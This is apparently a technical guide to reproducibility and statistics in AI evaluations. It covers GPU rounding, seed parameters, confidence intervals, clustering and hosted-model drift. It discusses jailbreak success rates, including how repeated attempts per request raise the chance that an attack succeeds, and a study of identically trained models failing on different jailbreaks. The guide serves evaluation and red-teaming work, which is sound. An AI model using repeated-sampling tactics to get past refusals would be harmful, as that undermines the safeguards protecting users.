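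A difference in the last digits of the token scores usually doesn't change which token ranks highest. It can when two tokens are nearly tied, which is more likely to happen at some point in a long response. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so everything that follows may differ too.

Thinking Machines measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged later, since no complete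 text appeared more than 78 times.

Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader would probably accept either. Thinking Machines counted the texts without scoring them and tested only one prompt on one model, so its experiment doesn't show how much a benchmark score would change. The effect is presumably larger for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, because their texts can diverge long before the part that the harness scores.

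Rounding can also change the output at higher temperatures, even with the same seed. Suppose rounding moves the logit of "Sorry" in the first row of the table by 0.001. The boundaries between the tokens then move slightly, and about one draw in 3,500 gives a different token. Over a response of 1,000 such tokens, the chance of at least one change is about 25%.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the kernels to compute each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. It calls such kernels batch-invariant. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (in which the model combines information from earlier tokens) needed the change because they involve long sums.

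For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, though this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder, because a long text may need several cores even for a single request. An ordinary kernel divides the text evenly into as many parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, for example 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, so the number of parts depends on the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

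With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM, an open-source inference engine, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts in its default mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention kernel took 42. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into making the kernels fast, so these times are weak evidence of how much determinism has to slow generation.

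The company published the kernels as a library, with an example that runs vLLM in a deterministic mode, but the release left out the changes that attention needs for fixed-size parts. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model in such a mode should record that it was on, along with the GPU type and software versions, because a different GPU or PyTorch version can still change the rounding. Without such a mode, the evaluator should also record how many requests the harness sends at once, because that number helps determine the batches. For a hosted model, only the provider can install batch-invariant kernels.

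### What providers offer

A provider can let users send a seed with each request, which its servers then use to sample tokens. OpenAI introduced this option on 6 November 2023 for gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it promised developers "(mostly) consistent outputs" if they kept the seed and all other settings the same and the system_fingerprint in the responses didn't change.

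In a demonstration in the same guide, OpenAI requested a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, with seed 123, temperature 0 and the same fingerprint each time, and got four different texts. OpenAI concluded that the seed made the results much more consistent, because these texts were more alike than five from an earlier run without a seed. But the earlier run also used a higher temperature, 0.7. The lower temperature probably accounts for most or all of the improvement, since at temperature 0 there is no random draw for the seed to reproduce.

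Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* describes a better test, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft asked the model for a story about the beginning of the universe, three times without a seed and three times with seed 42, at temperature 0.7 and with a 50-token limit. Without a seed, the three stories were different. With the seed, the first two were identical, and the third matched them for two sentences before it diverged. Three independent draws would be very unlikely to agree for that long, so the seed clearly had an effect.

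Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that a higher limit on response length generally increases the variation. This is to be expected if small rounding differences occasionally change a token. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed seven models that support the seed, the newest from July 2024.

OpenAI has since begun to retire the seed parameter. *Create chat completion*, the official reference for its older interface, marks the seed as deprecated, although it still describes a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. The parameter list for the newer Responses interface doesn't include a seed. Evaluators have to use Responses to test GPT-6 Astra as an agent, so they cannot send a seed in those tests.

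In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user recommends setting top_p to 0.000001 instead of using a seed. Top_p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up that share of the probability, so a value this small leaves only the top token. This amounts to greedy decoding, which still varies with the rounding of the logits.

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, promises more than OpenAI or Microsoft. According to its documentation, the same seed in consecutive requests gives the same tokens, and a temperature of 0 always gives the same output. In its example, two requests for a random word with seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia". Such a short answer is a weak test, because the 1,000 responses about Feynman also agreed for their first 102 tokens. Cohere doesn't promise long-term reproducibility, because updates to the model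 may invalidate a seed.

The request parameters documented for Anthropic's Ruby library don't include a seed, and Anthropic warns that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't accept top_p or top_k, which limits the draw to a given number of tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can fail if they set the temperature. An evaluator who cannot request greedy decoding has to treat every response as a random draw.

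### Four seeds in one field

The entry "seed: 42" can refer to different random processes. In Microsoft's demonstration, 42 is the seed for the token draws. In Thinking Machines' script, it determines the order in which eight numbers are added, and in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* it identifies a training run. A record needs a separate, named field for each seed.

| Seed for | What it controls | Software that has to use it | What to save as well |
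|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw behind each token | The inference engine or the provider's server | Every response |
| Items | Which items the harness picks, and their order | The harness | The item identifiers, in order |
| Search | The random choices of an attack program or agent | That program | Every attempt, including failures |
| Training | The starting weights, the order of the data, or both | The training code | The weights |

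The seed for items is the most dependable of these for an evaluator who uses a hosted model, because everything it controls happens on the evaluator's own machine. If a harness draws 100 harmful requests from a pool of 1,000, two different seeds give selections that share only about 10 requests on average, so two evaluators can run the same benchmark on largely different requests. The same seed gives the same selection only while the pool and the code stay the same. Many harnesses use one random generator for several purposes, such as picking items and then shuffling the answer options, so adding one random choice near the start changes all the later ones even with the same seed. Saving the list of item identifiers avoids the problem.

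The search seed applies when a program looks for a successful attack partly at random, or when an agent makes random choices during a task. It fixes the program's first attempt. Later attempts usually depend on the model's earlier responses, so one different response can lead two searches with the same seed to different attempts and results. Finding out what the program tried therefore requires a log of its attempts.

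### Models that differ only in their training seed

A developer who trains a model twice on the same data gets two different models. Researchers usually test jailbreaks, attack prompts that get past a model's refusals, on one trained model and attribute the result to its data and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model trained in the same way would fail on the same prompts.

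Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models trained on 25 data recipes, which are different selections and mixtures of text. For each recipe, it includes three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in the seed that sets their starting weights and the order of the data. They gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, using a different seed for the order of the examples each time, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at temperature 1. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its responses that were not refusals.

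They compared pairs of models by correlating these failure rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses. Two models built on the same base model correlated at 0.984, so they failed on nearly the same prompts. For two models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

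Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the safety-training seed. These shares are very uncertain, and the interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Chang and colleagues measured how often researchers would misjudge which of two data recipes gives safer models if they trained only one model on each. For every pair of recipes, they compared rankings based on single models with the ranking based on the average of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the opposite ranking in 23.4% of comparisons, where coin tosses would give 50%. The real error rate is probably somewhat higher, because each single model is also one of the six in the average used as the correct answer.

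The rate is high because the differences between recipes are small compared with the differences between training runs. Estimating a recipe's average failure rate from one model gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, while the standard deviation of average failure rates across recipes is 3.5 points. Using three base models reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

Comparisons between attacks were even less stable. The attack that worked best on one model also worked best on a model with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the two models shared a base model.

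Recording the training seed isn't enough to reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, code and data, and with bit-identical starting weights. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the 0.814 for models with different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a base model. The two new runs used the same hardware and software and still correlated at only 0.851.

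Chang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to nondeterminism in the GPUs. Unlike ordinary use, training includes a step that works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights. According to Thinking Machines, a common version of this step adds numbers in the order in which the cores finish, so this explanation may well be right for training even though it fails for ordinary use. A reader who needs the same model therefore needs its weights, or at least a hash of them to check a copy against.

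The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, and all came from one family with similar safety training, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown. The judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which an audit against human labels reduced to 27.8%. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and again found that models with the same base model agreed more closely than models with different ones.

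The training seed doesn't matter for a claim about a single set of weights, such as "8% of attacks succeeded on this snapshot." A claim that a dataset or training method makes models safer is about all the models it could produce, so it needs several training runs, and the record should include how many.

### Whether to record a seed that the provider ignores

If the provider of a hosted model ignored the seed, storing the number won't help anyone sample the same text again, and "seed: 42" on its own may lead readers to think it will. Recording whether the evaluator sent a seed and whether the interface supported one prevents this misunderstanding. A reader who sees "no seed parameter" next to a Claude result knows to compare success rates over repeated runs, and won't take a different response as evidence of a mistake.

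Many harnesses take a single seed from the command line, pass it to the provider for sampling, and also use it to select the test items. The seed is therefore worth keeping even if the provider ignored it, because it may be the only record of which items were in the test.

A seed that the provider honours can cause a more serious error. Suppose an evaluator sends each of 100 requests five times with the same seed, and the provider returns the same tokens each time. The harness then scores 500 responses, but they are 100 responses counted five times each. To get five separate draws per request, the evaluator would need a different seed for each draw. A reader can find the mistake only if the record includes the seed for each draw or the responses themselves.

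Other sampling settings can also fail to reach the model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 without reporting an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes a bug in the company's software for building agents. When a developer set the temperature to 0, the software treated the zero as a missing value and left it out, so Claude ran at its default temperature of about 1. An evaluator using that version would have reported greedy decoding while Claude sampled at random. In the three-token example, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 raises the chance of "Sure" from 0 to 24.5%. To catch such a bug, the evaluator has to store the request as it left the machine, because the configuration file would still show a temperature of 0.

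## Sample size and the difference chance alone can make

If an evaluator runs the same test twice on an unchanged system, the two scores will usually differ a little, because the system's responses vary and the harness may pick different items. The sample size determines how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

### The margin around a score

Suppose each attack on a model succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Over many runs of n attacks each, the observed success rate varies around p with a standard deviation, called the standard error (SE), of

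SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of runs give a rate within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of p. Evaluators don't know p, so they usually put the observed rate into the formula and report that rate plus or minus 1.96 SE as a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the difference between the rates of two independent runs is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 1.4 times the standard error of a single run if both have the same sample size and similar rates.

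| Trials per run | 95% margin at a rate of 50% | Same, for the difference of two runs | 95% margin at a rate of 8% | Same, for the difference of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 19.6 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With 100 trials each, two runs of the same model could score 45% and 57% by chance alone. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials.

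A row with a "±" figure should have a label for it, because some authors use the sign for one standard error and others for the 95% margin, which is about twice as large. Biderman and colleagues give ±2.86 and ±2.56 points for Mistral-7B's scores on the science questions in the two prompt styles. The test has 1,172 questions, so these figures are 95% margins, and the 22-point gap between the scores is far too large to be due to chance.

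### Low rates and small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, and attack evaluations often have both. For 4 successes in 50 attempts, it runs from 0.5% to 15.5%. For 0 successes in 50, it runs from 0% to 0%, although 50 failed attempts don't rule out a later success.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error for each possible true rate instead of the one for the observed rate. It contains every p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The endpoints are the solutions of (p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p) / n, which are

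[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a success rate of 8%, the 95% Wilson interval is 3.2% to 18.8% with 4 successes in 50, and 7.3% to 8.8% with 400 in 5,000. At the larger sample size, it is almost the same as the interval from the usual normal approximation.

If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this shortcut, called the rule of three, 0 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The Wilson interval for the same result extends to 3.7%, mainly because it leaves 2.5% of the probability above its upper end instead of 5%.

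Evertz and colleagues tested whether seven models had memorised a public dataset of software vulnerabilities. They gave each model the first halves of 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, and asked for the full text. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but with only 100 messages tested, any of the models might still be able to complete up to about 3% of the messages in the dataset.

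Researchers disagree about whether the usual interval is good enough for language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it based on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of items. They simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items, for each of 100 true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, only 92.5% of the "95%" CLT intervals contained the true rate, and the share was lower for smaller samples. The Wilson intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

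The average of 92.5% understates the problem for attack rates. If the true rate is 3% and the evaluator runs 100 trials, then under the binomial distribution the usual interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which treats all true rates as equally likely beforehand and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution after s successes in n trials. Their simulations favour this method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally no worse than the CLT ones. They accept that the CLT is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and work as well in large samples. That seems right, at least for a single success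 rate. Readers can compute any of these intervals from a row that contains the numbers of successes and trials.

### Which snapshot differences are clear

The attack success rates that Evertz and colleagues measured for OpenAI's snapshots can now be checked against chance. The test statistic z is the difference between two rates divided by its standard error. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of comparisons. With about 1,000 attempts per snapshot, the widest gap in each model family gives these results (ignoring the sign of z):

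| Model | Attack success rates | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% and 16.11% | 8.6 | 8.9 to 14.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% and 8.05% | 1.2 | −1.0 to 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% and 2.31% | 0.8 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% and 0.10% | 2.7 | 0.3 to 1.6 |

Only the GPT-3.5 Turbo difference is clear. The GPT-4o difference comes from about 10 successes against 1, too few for the normal approximation. If the two snapshots were equally vulnerable, each of the 11 successes would be equally likely to come from either, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be 1.2%. But this is the widest of three gaps between GPT-4o snapshots, and the widest of several gaps is more likely to look significant by chance.

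The GPT-4 result doesn't establish that the two snapshots are equally robust, since the older one could be 4 points more vulnerable. To claim that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence bounds. It also compares two samples from the same model to show how large a difference the method measures when the model hasn't changed.

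A rate of 4.63% can't come from exactly 1,000 scored attempts, because that would mean 46.3 successes. Either the number of scored attempts was different or the rate is an average of something else, such as separate rates for each attack type. Eight of the ten snapshot rates match whole numbers of successes out of 994 (46 of 994 is 4.63%, and 80 is 8.05%). A few trials may have failed, or the harness may have split 1,000 attempts equally between 14 attack types and dropped the remainder, since 994 is 14 × 71. TheBloke's CodeLlama rates fit 98 attempts, which is 14 × 7, and all seven Llama 3.1 rates fit 996, which is 12 × 83. Evertz and colleagues describe 16 attack types, but an equal split between 16 would give 992 attempts, which doesn't fit 4.63%.

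If this reconstruction is correct, Llama 3.1 and the OpenAI models were tested on different sets of attacks, so their rates aren't comparable. Using 994 attempts hardly changes the z values above. Listing the effective n in each row (the number of attempts counted in the rate) would have settled whether the reconstruction is correct, especially alongside the number of attack types.

### What n has to count

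Suppose an evaluator plans to send 100 attack requests five times each, but 20 of the 500 calls time out, and 40 of the remaining 480 attacks succeed. The success rate is 8.3% if the harness leaves out the timed-out calls and 8.0% if it counts them as unsuccessful attacks. If all 20 attacks had gone through and succeeded, the rate would have been 12%. The record therefore needs the number of trials scored and the number of calls that failed or were excluded, with the reason for each, as well as the planned number of requests and repeats per request.

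It matters why trials are missing, because they are often not missing at random. For example, a provider's filter may block the most dangerous requests, or long responses may time out more often than refusals, which tend to be short.

The record should also include any attacks that the evaluator tried and discarded. Suppose someone tests 50 variants of a prompt on 20 requests each, and every variant has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 89% chance that at least one variant will succeed 5 or more times, an observed rate of at least 25%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) guards against this by screening candidate jailbreaks on a few samples, then confirming them with a test whose size depends on two error rates: the chance of accepting a jailbreak that only just reaches the threshold, and the chance of missing one that exceeds it by a set amount.

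### Several attempts per request

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, this is 9.6% at 10 attempts and 63% at 100.

The formula is for a single request, and using the average p of a whole test set can give the wrong answer. If half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of requests are broken after 100 attempts. The evaluator needs the results for each request. From n recorded attempts with c successes, the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success is

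1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this estimate, which is correct on average if the attempts are independent. With 1 success in 5 attempts and k = 2, it gives 40%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 36%, which is too low on average.

*Cortex* also counts an adaptive attack as a single trial with a fixed budget, because each step builds on the model's earlier responses and the steps are therefore not independent samples.

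The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, then after 100 attempts at each request it will report 63% of requests as broken even if no attack worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating harmful requests unchanged gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check only looked for typical refusal phrases. With Qwen3 as the judge, the rate was 50%, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. The remaining successes may not all be real, since more samples also produce more incoherent responses that can fool a judge.

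Confidence intervals don't account for systematic error. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a measure can be perfectly stable over repeated runs and still be systematically wrong. In that case, running more trials only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

### Related items and repeated draws

The standard error formula is valid only if the trials are independent. Ten rewordings of one harmful request are not, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The usual remedy is to add up each cluster's deviations from the average score before squaring them:

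SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )²

s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. If the items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from s̄ tend to have the same sign, so the square of their sum is large. If the items are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without adjusting for clusters of related questions. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the adjusted error to the unadjusted one gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

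| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (each question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise relative to how much individual scores vary. The number of clusters therefore belongs in the record beside n. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

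Repeated draws on the same item also form a cluster. If there are m draws per item and the correlation between their scores is ρ, then N trials give the same precision as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 requests with five draws each, the effective sample size is 500 if the draws are uncorrelated, 167 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if all five responses always get the same score. At a success rate of 8%, the 95% margins of error are ±2.4, ±4.1 and ±5.3 percentage points, respectively.

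*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, ran 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and computed Wilson intervals with n = 5,000. If the five results for each prompt always agreed, the intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide. Measuring how much they agreed would require the individual results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error, but Miller's factor of three is for different questions about the same passage.

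Whether n = 5,000 is wrong also depends on the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST says evaluators must calculate the two differently. For a claim about those 1,000 prompts alone, the only uncertainty comes from the draws, and n = 5,000 gives an interval that is, if anything, too wide. For a claim about jailbreak prompts in general, the selection of prompts adds uncertainty that more draws cannot remove.

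Miller quantifies this limit. Let x be an item's true success rate and σ² the variance of a single draw on that item. With n items and K draws each, the variance of the average score is

( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² across items. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Going from one draw to two then reduces the variance by a third, and going to six reduces it by five ninths, but even infinitely many draws reduce it by only two thirds. Doubling the number of items halves it. New items are therefore the better use of a budget if the evaluator can get them.

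Setting the temperature to 0 is not a good way to reduce the variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single draw per question at temperature 1, but repeated draws can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the expected score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

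### The same items in both runs

An evaluator who gives two systems the same items can compare them item by item. Some requests are easier to get past any model than others, and this variation cancels out in the comparison.

For results that are either success or failure, the standard method is McNemar's test. It uses only the items on which the two runs disagree. If b items succeeded only in run A and c only in run B, the statistic is z = (b − c) / √(b + c). Suppose run A has 50 successes in 100 requests and run B has 40. Treating the runs as independent gives z = 1.4, which is easily explained by chance. The item results could be either of the following, among many other possibilities:

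| Succeeded in both | Only in A | Only in B | In neither | McNemar's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 12 | 2 | 48 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 1.4 |

With a split of 12 to 2, the difference is probably real. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 1.3%, by an exact calculation, which is preferable for so few disagreements. With a split of 30 to 20, the evidence is no stronger than before. Both cases produce the same two rows in a results table, "50%, n = 100" and "40%, n = 100", so a reader can run the test only if the bundle stores each item's score under an identifier shared by both runs.

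With several draws per item, the evaluator can average each system's scores on each item, then compute the ordinary standard error of the differences between the two systems. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions, and suggests also publishing the correlation between their scores. A reader who has only the two models' standard errors and this correlation, r, can then calculate the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B).

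### Choosing the sample size in advance

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an update has raised a model's attack success rate from 10% to 15%. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each of two independent runs needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 trials

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 puts the expected result far enough above the threshold that 80% of experiments exceed it. With only 100 trials per run, the power is about 19%. The observed difference would also have to be at least 9 points to be significant, so an evaluator who detected the change would estimate it at nearly twice its true size or more.

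Miller gives a version of the formula for paired runs with repeated draws. Its middle term is the variance of the difference between the two models' true scores on an item, plus each model's draw variance divided by its number of draws. His example assumes no draw variance, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each model, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. He calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, he uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, which should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The correct number of questions is about 730.

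Clustering increases the number of trials needed. If the evaluator in the 10%-to-15% example draws five responses per request, and scores for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, each run needs three times as many trials, about 2,050, from 410 different requests. Using the same requests in both runs would reduce that number by an amount that depends on how strongly the two runs' results are correlated. The evaluator can estimate both correlations from a small pilot run before starting the full one.

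## The date and the changes hosted models undergo

When two runs of the same test differ by more than chance can explain, the provider may have changed the model between them. In an early example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mathematics problems, sensitive questions and programming tasks in March 2023 and again in June, and the results differed widely. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, a result cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026).

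Chishti and colleagues say this happened without any version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison was between explicitly different versions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI altered a fixed version. The drop also doesn't prove that the programs got worse, because a correct program fails this test if the model adds any explanation to it. Chance is an unlikely cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked a version the same thing again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

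### Version drift and product drift

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with new servers, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model behind a name, replaces it or redirects requests to a successor.

Version drift can be deliberate, as when OpenAI repaired image encoding in September 2026. Anthropic also caused drift when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, after customers had been unable to use the model for almost three weeks. Attack success rates from before and after that break measure different defences. Drift can also be accidental. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, which misrouted up to 16% of requests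 for Claude Sonnet 4 and put stray characters into some responses.

A reader who has only a model name and a date can usually look up which model the name referred to, because providers usually publish the date on which they retire or redirect a model. They rarely date changes to how they serve a model. OpenAI says that its server configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but Facchini found no document that dates such a change to the OpenAI model in the audit. An evaluator who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the provider changed how it serves the model or silently replaced it.

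### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini ran the same fairness test three times over 13 months. The prompt gives the model the role of an experienced venture capitalist and includes a short pitch for a language-learning app, with the founder's name and university. The model decides whether to invest and how many euros. The 36 names and six universities make 216 founder profiles, and Facchini sent each one 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls per model for each pitch. Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026, and six on 18 and 19 October 2026 with five more pitches added, for a total of 248,400 calls.

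Only one of the four models from 2025, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini's program saved every prompt to a file on both dates, and the two files are byte-for-byte identical, so the prompts cannot explain a difference in the results.

The table gives the effect of each founder characteristic on the amount as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It compares names with white American names, and foreign universities with American ones.

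| Founder characteristic | 14 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
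| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects, with the 36 names treated as clusters, shows a difference between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). It is much less certain which effects changed, because none is significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. For example, the premium for an elite university fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. The drop would be significant if every call were independent (p = 0.029), but it is not significant with clustering by name (p = 0.585).

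The October run helps show how much the results vary over a short time. Facchini found no detectable difference between September and October 2026 in any of the nine effects. Facchini calculated that the elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks. That ratio is unreliable because the five-week change was only about 0.01, so a slightly different October result would have altered it greatly. The effect of a Latinx name changed about as much in five weeks as in the whole year.

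The record of the first run also has gaps. In 2025, Facchini's program didn't store the served-model string, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that gpt-4.1 produced those responses is the code that requested it. By the second run, the program had begun to store the served model and retry failed calls. Facchini reports identical code and settings only for September and October 2026, so a cause on the evaluator's side is harder to rule out for the year-long comparison.

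The audit is a preprint about fairness in one invented task, and Facchini wrote its current hypotheses about drift after collecting the data from both Septembers. It did not measure attack success rates, which could be either more stable or less stable than its fairness results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a result closer to security. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a model alias, so the reversal may have been product drift.

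### Retirement, redirection and notice

Facchini could not repeat the 2025 test on the other three models. Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June 2026, and Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, removed it from its shared service on 14 May. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, on 14 January 2027.

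A redirected name is riskier than a retired one because requests still succeed. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October. In Facchini's test, the elite premium was 0.41 for the older model in September and 0.61 for the newer one in October, so a rerun under the old name after that date could easily look like a failed reproduction.

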